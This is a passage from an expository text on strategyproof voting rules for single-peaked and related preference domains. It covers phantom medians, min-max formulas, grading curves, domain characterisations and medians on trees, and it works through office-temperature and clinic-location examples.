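The second result follows quickly. If everybody wants the bottom of the scale, an efficient rule must choose it, so *b*₀ is at the bottom, and likewise *b*ₙ is at the top. These two phantoms cancel in the median, which leaves *n* − 1. Conversely, *n* − 1 phantoms are too few to put the median below every peak or above every peak, and any outcome between the lowest and highest peaks is efficient. Efficiency can be weakened to requiring that the rule be onto, because if *b*₀ were above the bottom of the scale, no outcome below *b*₀ could ever win.

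### Rules that treat people differently

The third result drops anonymity. In symbols, the outcome is

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = min over *S* ⊆ *N* of [ max { *a*(*S*), *x*ᵢ : *i* ∈ *S* } ].

*N* is the set of all *n* people, *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s peak, and *S* ranges over all 2ⁿ groups of people in *N*, including the empty group and *N* itself. The designer fixes a number *a*(*S*) in advance for each group. The formula takes the highest number among *a*(*S*) and the peaks of the group's members, which for the empty group is just *a*(*S*). The outcome is the lowest of these 2ⁿ values.

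Weymark proves that, for any such rule, *a*(*S*) is the outcome when everyone in *S* reports the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. It is the lowest point to which *S* can pull the outcome when everyone else opposes it. A larger group can pull the outcome at least as low, so *a*(*T*) is never above *a*(*S*) if *T* contains *S*. Each group *S* puts a ceiling on the outcome at its highest peak or *a*(*S*), whichever is higher, and the outcome is the lowest of these ceilings.

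The table applies the formula to Ana, Ben and Carla, with peaks at 2, 5 and 9, under three choices of the parameters.

| Group *S* | Highest peak in *S* | *a*(*S*), ordinary median | *a*(*S*), Ana is dictator | *a*(*S*), Ana has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Carla | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana and Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
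| Ana and Carla | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| All three | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Outcome** | | **5** | **2** | **4** |

For the ordinary median, any two people can pull the outcome to 0, but nobody can alone. Ana and Ben have the lowest ceiling, 5. Ana is a dictator when every group that includes her can pull the outcome to 0 and no other group can pull it below 10. Her ceiling is then her peak, and no other group's ceiling is lower.

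In the last column, the outcome stays at the status quo of 4 unless Ana and at least one colleague want to move it in the same direction. Ana alone, or Ben and Carla together, can keep the outcome from rising above 4, but lowering it further takes Ana and one of the others. Ben and Carla both want an outcome above 4 and Ana does not, so it stays at 4. If Ana's peak were 6, the outcome would be 6.

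If a rule is anonymous, *a*(*S*) can depend only on how many people are in *S*, so the 2ⁿ parameters reduce to *n* + 1. In the column for the ordinary median, the rule's four phantoms are 10 for no people, 10 for one, 0 for two and 0 for three. Moulin proved the median results and the min-max result separately. Weymark derived the median results from the min-max result by showing that the min-max formula, with parameters that depend only on the size of *S*, always equals the median of the peaks and the phantoms.

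### Doing without the tops-only assumption

Moulin assumed that a rule uses only the voters' peaks. Some strategyproof rules also use other information about preferences, such as the majority vote between 20 and 24 degrees, which no set of phantoms can reproduce.

It is unusual because there is a gap between its two possible outcomes, 20 and 24. Weymark proved that when people may have any single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule is tops-only if and only if its possible outcomes form an unbroken interval of the available options. Suppose, for example, that everyone's ideal is 21. If they all prefer 20 to 24, the rule must choose 20 to be strategyproof, and if they all prefer 24, it must choose 24. The peaks are the same in both cases, so the rule must use more information than the peaks.

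An onto strategyproof rule has no gaps in its range, so it is tops-only. The second result therefore doesn't need the tops-only assumption, and neither does a designer who wants every setting on the scale to be achievable.

Barberà and Jackson (1994), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, described all strategyproof rules on the real line, including those whose possible outcomes leave gaps. The outcome under these rules depends on each person's favourite among the outcomes that can win. Someone whose peak falls in a gap may like its two edges equally, so the description must also include strategyproof ways of breaking such ties.

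Ching (1998), in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, replaced tops-only with continuity, which requires that a small change in people's preferences change the outcome only slightly. The vote between 20 and 24 is not continuous, because a slight change in one person's preferences can move the office temperature by four degrees. Ching found that the strategyproof and continuous rules are exactly those in Moulin's third result, written in a different form with 2ⁿ parameters. These theorems all assume that people may have any single-peaked preferences. If everyone prefers whatever is nearer to their peak, more rules are strategyproof, as the next section explains.

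### Phantom functions and grading curves

The min-max formula is hard to use in a large group, because with 20 people it has 1,048,576 parameters and compares as many groups. Jennings and colleagues found a way to write these unequal rules as medians too. Their *phantom function* assigns an outcome to each way of placing everybody at one end of the scale or the other. The only condition is that moving a person from the bottom to the top never lowers the outcome. The function contains the same information as the parameters *a*(*S*), but finding the outcome for a particular set of peaks takes only *n* + 1 of its values.

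The procedure ranks people from the highest peak to the lowest. The first phantom is the outcome that the function assigns when everyone is at the bottom. The second is the outcome when only the person with the highest peak is at the top, the third is the outcome when the two highest are, and so on until everyone is. A group of 20 would therefore look up 21 values. The rule's outcome is the median of these phantoms and the real peaks. With Ana's veto, the phantoms are 0, 0, 4 and 10, and adding the peaks 2, 5 and 9 gives a median of 4, as before.

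Unlike in an anonymous rule, the phantoms now depend on who has the high peaks. If Ana and Carla exchanged peaks, the phantoms would be 0, 4, 10 and 10, and the outcome would be 5.

For anonymous rules on a scale from 0 to *R*, Jennings and colleagues offer an even shorter description, the *grading curve*. This is an increasing function *g* that gives the share of people whose support each level needs. The outcome is the highest level *y* for which

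(number of people whose report is at least *y*) / *n* ≥ *g*(*y*).

(Strictly, the outcome is the supremum of such levels.) With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, everyone supports levels up to 2, two-thirds support levels above 2 and up to 5, and one-third support levels above 5 and up to 9. If the curve is at one half everywhere above 0, the outcome is 5, the median. If the curve is at nine-tenths instead, only unanimous support is enough, so the outcome is 2.

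The curve is most useful when the number of voters can change. Moulin's theorem applies to each group size separately, so the phantoms for five people need not be related to the phantoms for four. An office could take the highest peak when an odd number of people vote and the lowest when an even number do. This rule is strategyproof at every turnout. But when all five colleagues vote, the office is at 26, and the one who wants 18 can bring it down to 20 by staying at home.

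Jennings and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *consistency*, which requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same level, they also choose it when they vote together. A strategyproof and anonymous rule is consistent exactly when the same grading curve defines it for every number of voters. If the rule is also onto, no voter can gain by abstaining.

### Evenly spaced phantoms

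The simplest curve is a straight line, *g*(*y*) = *y*/*R*. Under it, a level three-tenths of the way up the scale needs the support of three-tenths of the people. The corresponding phantoms are evenly spaced at 0, *R*/*n*, 2*R*/*n*, ..., *R*. Jennings and colleagues call this rule the linear median, and others call it the uniform median.

In the previous section's example, three people had peaks at 0 and two had peaks at 10, so the median was 0 and the mean was 4. On a scale from 0 to 10, the evenly spaced phantoms for five people are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Together with the peaks they make the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 10, whose median is the sixth number, 4. The rule gives the same answer as the mean here, but nobody can gain by misreporting.

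The median with evenly spaced phantoms equals the mean whenever every report is at one end of the scale or the other. This property is called *proportionality*. For example, if two-fifths of the people report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom, the outcome must be two-fifths of the way up. Jennings and colleagues proved that this is the only strategyproof rule with that property. A strategyproof rule's outcomes when everyone votes at an extreme determine all its other outcomes, and proportionality specifies the outcome in each of those cases. An earlier proof by Freeman and colleagues also assumed anonymity and continuity, which are unnecessary on a line.

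The rule and the mean differ away from the extremes. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the inner phantoms are at 3⅓ and 6⅔, so the outcome is 5, while the mean is 5⅓. If Carla raised her report from 9 to 10, the mean would rise but the outcome would stay at 5.

In the office, on the scale from 15 to 30, the inner phantoms are at 18, 21, 24 and 27. With the five honest peaks, the outcome is 21, the same as when the colleagues averaged their reports and everyone exaggerated. The two match because the average of such exaggerated reports depends only on how many people are at each end of the scale, and it equals the value of the corresponding evenly spaced phantom. (If someone gets their ideal outcome in equilibrium, that outcome lies between two of these values, as it does under the phantom rule.) Evenly spaced phantoms therefore give honest people the result that averaging would give once everyone had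 worked out how to exaggerate.

They also recover some of what the ordinary median loses by ignoring distance. Jennings and colleagues showed that no strategyproof rule does better on average if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance and peaks are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best phantoms are different under other assumptions about where peaks tend to lie. Gershkov and colleagues calculated the best quotas for a range of such assumptions and found that, in large populations, these quotas shift the decision from the median voter's favourite towards the average voter's.

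Even spacing, however, depends on the scale used to measure the options. Suppose three people are choosing the size of a square flower bed with sides of up to 10 metres, and two want none while the third wants the maximum. If they vote on the length of the sides, the outcome is 3⅓ metres. If they vote on the area, from 0 to 100 square metres, it is 33⅓ square metres, which makes the sides almost 5.8 metres long. The ordinary median gives no flower bed either way. Jennings and colleagues proved that on a continuous scale, apart from constant rules, the only anonymous strategyproof rules that choose the same option after every such change of scale are those that always take the lowest peak, the second-lowest, or another fixed position in the order. These rules have all their phantoms at the ends of the scale. If the options have an order but no meaningful distances, as with a list of grades,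 there is little reason to call any set of phantoms evenly spaced.

### Choosing where the phantoms go

All of these rules are strategyproof on single-peaked preferences, so a designer needs another criterion to choose among them. One possibility is how well they resist manipulation when some people's preferences aren't single-peaked. Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, consider the set of preferences with which a person could sometimes gain by lying. They call one rule at least as manipulable as another if, for every person, its set contains the other rule's set.

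Comparing the manipulability of two anonymous rules that aren't constant requires only four phantoms from each. Of a rule's *n* + 1 phantoms, the lowest and highest bound its outer interval, and the second-lowest and second-highest bound its inner interval. A rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when its outer interval contains the other's outer interval and its inner interval contains the other's inner interval. The ordinary median in the office is among the most manipulable rules, because both its intervals cover the whole scale. A fixed default of 21 is among the least manipulable of the efficient rules, because its inner interval is a single point.

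This reverses the result for obvious manipulation by coalitions, where the median gave the best protection of any non-dictatorial rule in the family. The first criterion counts the kinds of preference that could ever give one person a reason to lie, while the second measures how many people must combine before they can recognise a profitable lie without knowing how the others will vote. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) proposes a third criterion, how much a voter must know about the others to manipulate safely.

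Another way to choose a rule leaves out incentives. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) consider a designer who collects only voters' peaks and so doesn't know how they rank the other options. They assume an odd number of voters and allow a rule to select several options. A rule is *peak-robust* if, whenever it selects *a*, it also selects every *x* that a majority would prefer to *a* under some single-peaked rankings consistent with the reported peaks.

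Most phantom rules fail this. With peaks at 2, 5 and 9 and phantoms at 3 and 4, the outcome is 4, but Ben and Carla are both certain to prefer 5. The same can happen under every efficient phantom rule except the ordinary median, because the median peak beats any other outcome in a majority vote, whatever the voters' full rankings are.

Nakada and Yoshimura add a second condition, *tail invariance*, under which changing the lowest and highest peaks must not affect the result as long as the peaks in between stay the same. They prove that the median is the only efficient rule that satisfies both conditions. Suppose a rule for the office returned every temperature from 20 to 23. The people with peaks at 21, 23 and 26 might all prefer 30 to 20, so the rule would have to return 30 too. Those with peaks at 18, 20 and 21 might all prefer 15 to 23, so it would also have to return 15. But everyone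 prefers 18 to 15, so 15 is inefficient. This argument fails only when there are peaks at both ends of the scale. Tail invariance covers that case, because the result would have to stay the same after those two peaks moved inwards.

A weaker form of peak-robustness requires the rule to add *x* only if a majority prefers it to *a* however one fills in the rankings. Only the *quantile rules* satisfy this condition along with efficiency, anonymity, tail invariance and two conditions on how the ends of the selected range respond to the peaks. A quantile rule selects everything between two fixed positions in the order of peaks, such as the second-lowest and the second-highest. In the office example, those two positions give the range 20 to 23.

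Peak-robustness and strategyproofness are different conditions, and neither implies the other. Peak-robustness involves comparing options while the reported peaks stay fixed, while strategyproofness involves comparing what one person gets from different reports. A fixed default is strategyproof but not peak-robust. With an even number of people, Nakada and Yoshimura show that any rule that always picks one of the two middle peaks meets their conditions, but under some of these rules a person can gain by lying. Suppose the four colleagues with peaks at 18, 20, 23 and 26 use the upper middle peak if it is an even number and the lower one otherwise. Honest reports give 20. The person who wants 23 can report 24 and get 24, which is one degree from their ideal instead of three.

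## Larger, smaller and similar preference domains

Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on the preference domain. If we exclude some preferences, every strategyproof rule stays strategyproof and others may become so, because this can only remove cases in which someone could gain by lying. If we admit more preferences, some rules may stop being strategyproof.

### Preferences that depend only on distance

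Suppose each colleague prefers temperatures closer to their ideal and is indifferent between two equally far from it. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, call these preferences symmetric single-peaked. A colleague whose ideal is 21 must now prefer 20 to 23, while ordinary single-peakedness allows either ranking. Only one such preference has any given peak, so the designer can infer the whole preference from the peak.

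More rules are strategyproof on this smaller domain. Suppose the heating can't hold any temperature strictly between 20 and 24. The office takes the median of the reports and, if it falls between them, moves to the nearer of the two, or to 20 if the median is 22. The honest reports of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26 have a median of 21, so the heating is set to 20.

Nobody can gain by lying, because each person's menu of possible medians is an interval. If their peak is on the menu, an honest report makes it the median, and the heating is set to the available temperature nearest to it. If their peak is above the menu, an honest report gives the highest temperature they can reach. That is the best one for them unless it is above their peak, which can happen only if the top of the menu is above 22 and the heating is set to 24. But then their peak is also above 22, so they prefer 24 to 20. The same reasoning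 covers peaks below the menu.

The rule is not strategyproof on the full single-peaked domain. The person whose ideal is 21 may prefer 24 to 20 if they feel the cold badly. By reporting 23, they raise the median to 23, and the office temperature is set to 24.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda proved that every strategyproof rule on the symmetric domain is a generalized median rule, with or without gaps of this kind. No fixed ballot may lie inside a gap, and the outcome must jump at the gap's midpoint. If the office switched from 20 to 24 at 21 instead of 22, a person with a peak of 21.5 could end up at 24 when they would rather have 20. When the median falls exactly at the midpoint, the designer may choose either end of the gap, as long as raising a report never lowers the outcome.

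Assuming symmetry adds only rules with gaps in the outcomes they can choose, so a designer who wants every temperature to be achievable gains nothing from it. The assumption helps when some options are impossible, such as plots of land where nobody can build, because the designer can still ask people only for their peaks.

### Flat tops

Some people are equally happy with any temperature from 20 to 22 degrees. Their satisfaction is level across this plateau and falls as the temperature moves further outside it. Such ties complicate strategyproofness because a person who is indifferent between several outcomes can still affect which one the others get.

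Dolors Berga described the strategyproof rules for single-plateaued preferences in 1998. Each rule first picks one point from each person's plateau, the set of options they like best, in a way that nobody else can exploit. It then applies Moulin's min-max formula to those points. The description leaves open which ways of picking the points cannot be exploited.

*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* uses a stronger condition that is easier to work with. Each person reports an interval of acceptable options. A rule is *robust* if, when someone drops the lowest option from their interval, the outcome either stays the same or moves from that option to the next one up. Similarly, when someone drops the highest option, the outcome either stays the same or moves from that option to the next one down. Every robust rule is strategyproof if the intervals are people's plateaus.

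More than one rule is robust. Suppose three people accept 18 to 24, 20 to 24 and 22 to 24 degrees. Taking the median of the lower ends is robust, but it gives 20, although all three accept 22. The *endpoint-median rule* enters both ends of every interval as separate ballots and takes the lower of the two middle ballots. Here the ballots are 18, 20, 22, 24, 24 and 24, so the rule sets the office to 22 degrees. The paper characterizes a family of robust, anonymous rules that also behave consistently when two electorates merge. The endpoint-median rule is the only member of this family that both picks from the overlap whenever all the intervals overlap and picks any option that more than half the voters report as their only acceptable one.

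### Single-crossing preferences

Single-peakedness restricts each person's ranking separately, while the single-crossing condition restricts how people's rankings relate to one another. A group's preferences are *single-crossing* if we can line up the people so that, whenever someone prefers the higher of two options, everyone further along the line does too. Income or ideology may provide such an order. Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, give the example of a model of redistributive taxation in which less productive people tend to prefer the higher of any two tax rates, though some people's preferences may not be single-peaked.

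Single-crossing and single-peakedness do not imply each other. Preferences in the first group below are single-crossing but not single-peaked, and those in the second are single-peaked but not single-crossing.

| | First group, best to worst | Second group, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18, 21, 26 | 20, 21, 26, 18 |
| Ben | 18, 26, 21 | 26, 21, 20, 18 |
| Carla | 26, 21, 18 | 21, 20, 18, 26 |

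In the first group, the order Ana, Ben, Carla works. Ben and Carla prefer 26 to 21, and only Carla prefers the warmer option in the other two pairs. But the group's preferences are not single-peaked under any ordering of the three temperatures, because each temperature comes last for somebody, and with single-peaked preferences the middle option never comes last.

In the second group, everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the temperature scale. Only Ana prefers 20 to 21, only Ben prefers 26 to 20, and only Carla prefers 18 to 26. Anyone who disagrees with both of the others about a pair must stand at an end of the line-up. This applies to all three people, but there are only two ends, so no line-up is possible.

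Saporiti and Tohmé proved that the median of the reported peaks is strategyproof and group strategyproof for single-crossing preferences when the number of people is odd. Suppose the outcome is Ben's peak, and Carla, who comes after him in the single-crossing order, has a higher peak. Ben prefers his peak to every lower alternative, so Carla does too, and she can't gain by pulling the median down.

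Their definition of strategyproofness is weaker than the usual one, however, because it covers only sets of reports that are single-crossing both before and after the lie. Take Ben from the first group, and suppose the other two people report peaks of 21 and 26. If Ben is honest, the outcome is 21, the temperature he likes least, but if he reports 26, he gets 26. The definition excludes this case because Ben's ranking and one with its peak at 21 can't both belong to a single-crossing group. Under the median, a person with single-peaked preferences can be honest without thinking about the others, whereas Ben has to trust that their reports fit the single-crossing pattern. Saporiti and Tohmé instead propose a two-stage procedure in which people choose a representative from among themselves, who then picks the option.

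### Single-dipped preferences

A town has to put a landfill somewhere along a road, and everybody wants it far from their own home. These preferences are *single-dipped*, and each person's favourite location is one end of the road or the other.

When preferences are single-dipped, no strategyproof rule that respects unanimous first choices can choose a site in the middle. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, credit this result to earlier work by Vikram Manjunath and by Barberà and colleagues. A short argument shows why for an efficient rule and three sites, west, middle and east. Suppose the middle site wins at some set of reports.

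1. Anyone who ranks the middle last can switch to the ranking west, middle, east. The middle must still win, because the person would have preferred any other result. Everyone's report now puts the middle second.
2. Let the people who put east first switch, one at a time, to east, west, middle. None of them can gain by switching, so the winner either stays in the middle or moves to the west. Once they have all switched, everyone's report puts west above the middle, so an efficient rule must choose west.
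3. Let the people who put west first switch to west, east, middle. West must still win, because otherwise a person with the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one.
4. If step 3 comes before step 2, the same reasoning makes east the winner. But the final reports are identical in both cases, so the rule would have to choose two different sites.

Single-dipped preferences therefore reduce the decision to a vote between the two ends. If the rule is anonymous, the east end wins when at least a fixed number of people prefer it.

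Basu Mallik and colleagues let the rule return a set of sites, such as a shortlist. They required every chosen site to be somebody's favourite, which leaves three possible outcomes: west, east or both. Someone who favours the west end ranks west first, both second and east last. The anonymous strategyproof rules then have two quotas instead of one. The rule returns only west if fewer than *q*₁ people favour east, only east if at least *q*₂ do, and both otherwise. With three people and quotas of 1 and 3, a unanimous group gets its favourite end and a divided group gets both. No coalition can gain by misreporting under any of these rules. The result also holds for preferences that aren't single-dipped, if everyone's favourite is at an end.

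A compromise is therefore possible, but only if the rule lists both ends. Basu Mallik and colleagues had the rule choose a stretch of road of fixed length and assumed that people compare stretches by their best sites first. Only the stretches at the two ends could then be chosen.

### Letting in people with two peaks

The example of the person in the thick jumper, who likes 26 best and 18 second, has already shown that people with two peaks can manipulate the median. Suppose a newcomer with the same ranking, 26, 18, 20, 21, 23, replaces the colleague who wanted 21, and the other four report 18, 20, 23 and 26. If the newcomer honestly reports 26, the median is 23, their least favourite, but if they report 18, it is 20.

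The other four still have no reason to lie, because the newcomer's slip is just another number to them.

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, worked out exactly which preferences keep each generalized median rule strategyproof. They assumed that the domain is *rich*, meaning that every option is the favourite in some permitted ranking. If everyone has some influence at every level of the scale, the rule is strategyproof exactly when, in every permitted ranking, a person prefers *b* to *c* whenever *b* lies between their peak and *c* and is an outcome the others could still bring about after that person reports honestly.

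The condition restricts *c* even when *c* cannot win after an honest report, because a lie might let it win. Suppose two people choose among 18, 20, 23 and 26 with one phantom at 23. One of them wants 18, and the other has the ranking 26, 18, 20, 23. If the second person honestly reports 26, only 23 and 26 can win, and the outcome is 23. If they report 18 instead, the outcome is 18, their second choice. Barberà and colleagues use an example of this form to show that an earlier condition, which allowed such preferences, was too weak.

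Under the ordinary median with three or more people, the others can bring about any temperature regardless of what one person reports. The condition then applies to every *b* between the peak and *c*, which makes it equivalent to single-peakedness, so the median is not strategyproof on any larger domain.

A fixed default of 21 allows more rankings than the median does. If someone reports 26, only temperatures from 21 to 26 can win. That person must like the office less as it cools from 26 to 21 and must like 21 more than anything below it, but may rank the temperatures below 21 in any order. The ranking 26, 23, 21, 18, 20, from best to worst, is therefore acceptable, even though it puts 18 above 20. Under the median, a person with this ranking would sometimes gain by lying, for example when reporting 18 would bring the office from 20 to 18.

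If a person has no influence over some steps of the scale, the condition applies separately to the stretches between those steps. Under a dictatorship, the condition restricts nobody's preferences, as expected from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

### What a good rule requires of the domain

Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010), in *On Domains That Admit Well-behaved Strategy-proof Social Choice Functions*, asked which domains allow at least one rule that is strategyproof, anonymous and tops-only, and that picks an option whenever everybody ranks it first. Their answer is the domains that satisfy a weaker form of single-peakedness.

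On a line, a domain is *semi-single-peaked* if there is one option, the threshold, that has the same role as the default in the last example. Everyone must like options less and less from their peak to the threshold, and must like every option beyond the threshold less than the threshold. Rankings are otherwise unrestricted. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, the threshold is a tax rate of 25 per cent. A taxpayer whose favourite rate is 10 per cent must like rates less and less as they rise from 10 to 25, and must like every rate above 25 less than 25. But this taxpayer may prefer 50 per cent to 45, or the reverse.

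Every semi-single-peaked domain has a good rule, the phantom median with all its phantoms at the threshold. The converse is harder to prove. If the number of people is even and the domain is rich enough, in a sense explained below, a good rule can exist only if the domain is semi-single-peaked on a line or a tree. Chatterji and colleagues derived the line or tree from the existence of the rule, without assuming that the options had any order.

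The richness assumption requires a chain of links between every pair of options. Two options are linked if the domain contains two rankings that put them first and second in opposite orders and are otherwise identical. In the full single-peaked domain, each temperature is linked to its neighbours, so the links connect the temperatures in order along the scale.

The main step of the proof shows that links cannot form a closed loop. Suppose 18, 21 and 26 are all linked to one another, and two people use a good rule.

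1. If one person names 18 and the other names 21, one of those two temperatures must win. Otherwise someone who ranks 18 first and 21 second would name 21 too, and get it. Suppose 18 wins.
2. Let the person naming 21 swap it for 26. Since 21 and 26 are linked, the swap need not change how either compares with 18, and 18 must still win. So 18 beats 26.
3. Go back to the first pair of reports, and let the person naming 18 swap it for 26. The winner must be 18 or 26, because that person could always have 18 back. By the reasoning of step 1, it must also be 26 or 21. So 26 beats 21.
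4. Let the person naming 21 swap it for 18. As in step 2, the winner doesn't change, so 26 beats 18.

Steps 2 and 4 involve the same two reports with the people exchanged, yet they have different winners, so the rule can't be anonymous. The proof needs an even number of people because it splits a larger group into two equal halves and treats each half as one person.

Chatterji and colleagues also showed that a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it is semi-single-peaked for every possible threshold. A designer who hasn't decided where to put the default therefore needs ordinary single-peakedness.

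Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, dropped the anonymity requirement. They kept the assumption about links, and also required the domain to contain two rankings that are exact opposites and to satisfy a technical condition on options with only one link. Every such domain that allows a non-dictatorial strategyproof rule respecting unanimity is either semi-single-peaked or *semi-hybrid*.

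The simpler *hybrid* domain has two thresholds. Rankings are single-peaked outside the thresholds and unrestricted between them, except that someone whose peak is outside must rank the nearer threshold above the other middle options. Chatterji and Zeng give the example of choosing a station for a sports complex on a railway that runs through a city. The railway is the only transport in the suburbs, so people there want a station near their own. A metro connects all the city stations, so people in the city may rank those stations in any order. A semi-hybrid domain also relaxes the restrictions on the suburban stations.

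If voters can rank the city stations in the middle in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem returns there. With two voters, any strategyproof and tops-only rule that respects unanimity makes one of them a dictator whenever both favourites are city stations. The rule can give the two voters more equal influence only in the suburbs.

Full single-peakedness does become necessary if we also assume that every unanimous strategyproof rule on the domain is tops-only. Chatterji and Zeng proved that such a domain is single-peaked if it has an anonymous strategyproof rule, and hybrid if it has only rules that treat voters unequally. These theorems don't cover every domain. For example, separable preferences over several dimensions lack the required links.

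### How much a manipulator has to know

The newcomer with two peaks gained by reporting 18 only because of what the others had reported. If two of the four others had reported 26 and the other two 18 and 20, reporting honestly would have given the newcomer 26, their favourite, while reporting 18 would have given 20. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (November 2026) measures how many of the other reports a person must know before they can lie without risk. A lie is *safe* if it can't leave the person worse off than honesty, whatever the unknown reports are. To count as a manipulation, it must also leave them better off in at least one case.

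Under the median, the newcomer needs to know three of the other four reports to be sure that a false report will do no harm. If the three are 18, 20 and 23, the office can't end up at 26 whatever the fourth person reports, and reporting 18 is always at least as good as reporting 26. If the newcomer knows only two reports, the other two people might both report 26, and then reporting honestly would put the office at 26.

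If the default is fixed at 21 and one colleague has reported 18, a newcomer who reports honestly can get only 21. If the newcomer reports 18 instead, the outcome is from 18 to 21, and the newcomer likes every outcome in that range at least as much as 21.

For an anonymous rule with *n* − 1 phantoms, the number of reports someone must know is one more than the number of phantoms at the bottom or at the top of the scale, whichever is smaller. This number is three for the median with five people, which has two phantoms at each end, and one for the fixed default, which has none at either end. When *n* is odd, the median requires (*n* + 1)/2 known reports, more than any other rule in this family. No anonymous, tops-only rule requires more if it respects unanimity and keeps the same winner when another voter switches to that winner.

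In a group of 1,001 people, a manipulator would thus need to know 501 reports to lie safely under the median. This is reassuring for large secret ballots, but much less so for an office where people talk. It also applies only to people who refuse any risk, since someone who has seen a reliable opinion poll may think a lie is worth trying without knowing any report for certain.

### How nearly single-peaked real preferences are

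Researchers usually measure how close a group is to single-peakedness by the share of its members in the largest subgroup whose rankings are all single-peaked on a common line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) compared this share before and after Deliberative Polls, where a random sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. The share rose after deliberation, and it rose more for issues that had attracted less public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Growing agreement does not explain the rise, because participants did not generally agree more about which option was best.

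Elections with many candidates fit single-peakedness less well. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, 2013) examined voters' rankings from two sets of election data. The rankings were far from single-peaked on any one line, but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions.

Such measurements can overstate how well a rule will work, because researchers choose the best-fitting line after seeing the rankings, and fewer people may fit a line announced beforehand. Under the median, though, people who fit the line have no reason to lie, no matter how many others don't fit it.

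## Trees and networks with cycles

Suppose three roads, each five kilometres long, run north, east and west from a junction, and the residents have to decide where along them to put a clinic. The possible sites form a *tree*, a network in which exactly one route joins any two points without doubling back. "Between" therefore has a clear meaning even though the sites don't lie on a line. A site lies between two others if it is on the route that joins them.

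A ranking is *single-peaked on a tree* if the options get worse along every route that leads away from the person's peak. Suppose three roads run north, east and west from a junction. Someone whose peak is at the north end must prefer the junction to every site on the other two roads, but may prefer the far end of the east road to a site just west of the junction.

Single-peakedness on a tree can be a weak condition. If the only options are a junction and the ends of the roads that meet there, a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it puts the junction first or second. With a junction and nine road ends, 725,760 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked, compared with 512 when the ten options lie on a line. Elkind and colleagues suggest that a tree may suit some party systems better than a line does. The moderate parties may have a clear order from left to right, while it is unclear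 whether a party focused on the environment is further left than one focused on women's rights.

### The median of a tree

The median can be found by starting at any point and moving into whichever branch from there contains more than half the peaks, then repeating this until no branch does. The search never turns back, because when more than half the peaks are ahead, fewer than half are behind. With an odd number of people, it ends at the same point wherever it starts.

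Suppose Ana's peak is at the north end, Ben's at the east end and Carla's at the west end. Each road holds only one of the three peaks, so the clinic goes at the junction, which is nobody's peak. On a line, the median of an odd number of peaks is always somebody's peak. If Ben's peak is instead two kilometres up the north road, that road holds two of the three peaks. The search goes up the north road and stops at Ben's peak, because only Ana's peak is further on and only Carla's is behind.

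Each step into a majority branch brings the clinic closer to more than half the peaks and takes it the same distance further from the others. The median therefore minimises the total distance to the peaks. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (2021) points out that a designer can get both honest reports and the smallest total distance on a tree.

Nobody gains by lying. Suppose Ana's peak is on one of the branches leading off from the median, *m*. If she reports another point on the same branch, every branch still holds as many reports as before, and the outcome stays at *m*. If she reports a point on a different branch, the outcome either stays at *m* or moves into that branch, where she likes every point less than *m* because it lies beyond *m* from her peak. For example, with the three peaks at the ends of the roads, if she reported a site three kilometres out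 on the east road, the clinic would move from the junction to that site, three kilometres further from her.

Coalitions fail to manipulate the rule for a similar reason. A coalition can move the outcome into a branch that holds fewer than half the true peaks only if a member whose peak is outside that branch reports a point inside it, and that member ends up worse off. Vannucci notes in *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules* that on trees, as on lines, coalitions cannot manipulate any strategyproof rule for the full single-peaked domain.

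The median also beats every other option in a majority vote. Any other option lies in a branch with fewer than half the peaks, and everyone whose peak is outside that branch prefers the median. Demange (1982) introduced single-peaked preferences on trees because they guarantee a majority winner without ruling out cycles among the other options.

Suppose three people all rank the junction first. The first person then ranks the ends of the roads in the order north, east, west; the second, east, west, north; and the third, west, north, east. The junction beats every other location by majority vote, but north beats east, east beats west, and west beats north. If the junction is unavailable, there is no majority winner. Demange proved that lines are the only trees on which such cycles can't occur.

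### All the strategyproof rules on a tree

Any three points on a tree have a median, the one point that lies on all three paths between them. Danilov (1994) showed in *The structure of non-manipulable social choice rules on a tree* that every strategyproof, tops-only rule on a tree breaks down, step by step, into medians of constant and dictatorial rules.

For example, a rule can first take the median of the junction, Ana's peak and Ben's peak. This median is the junction unless both peaks are on the same road, in which case it is whichever peak is closer to the junction. The rule then takes the median of that result, Carla's peak and the junction. The clinic now leaves the junction only if all three want it on the same road, so the junction is a fixed default like the one on the line.

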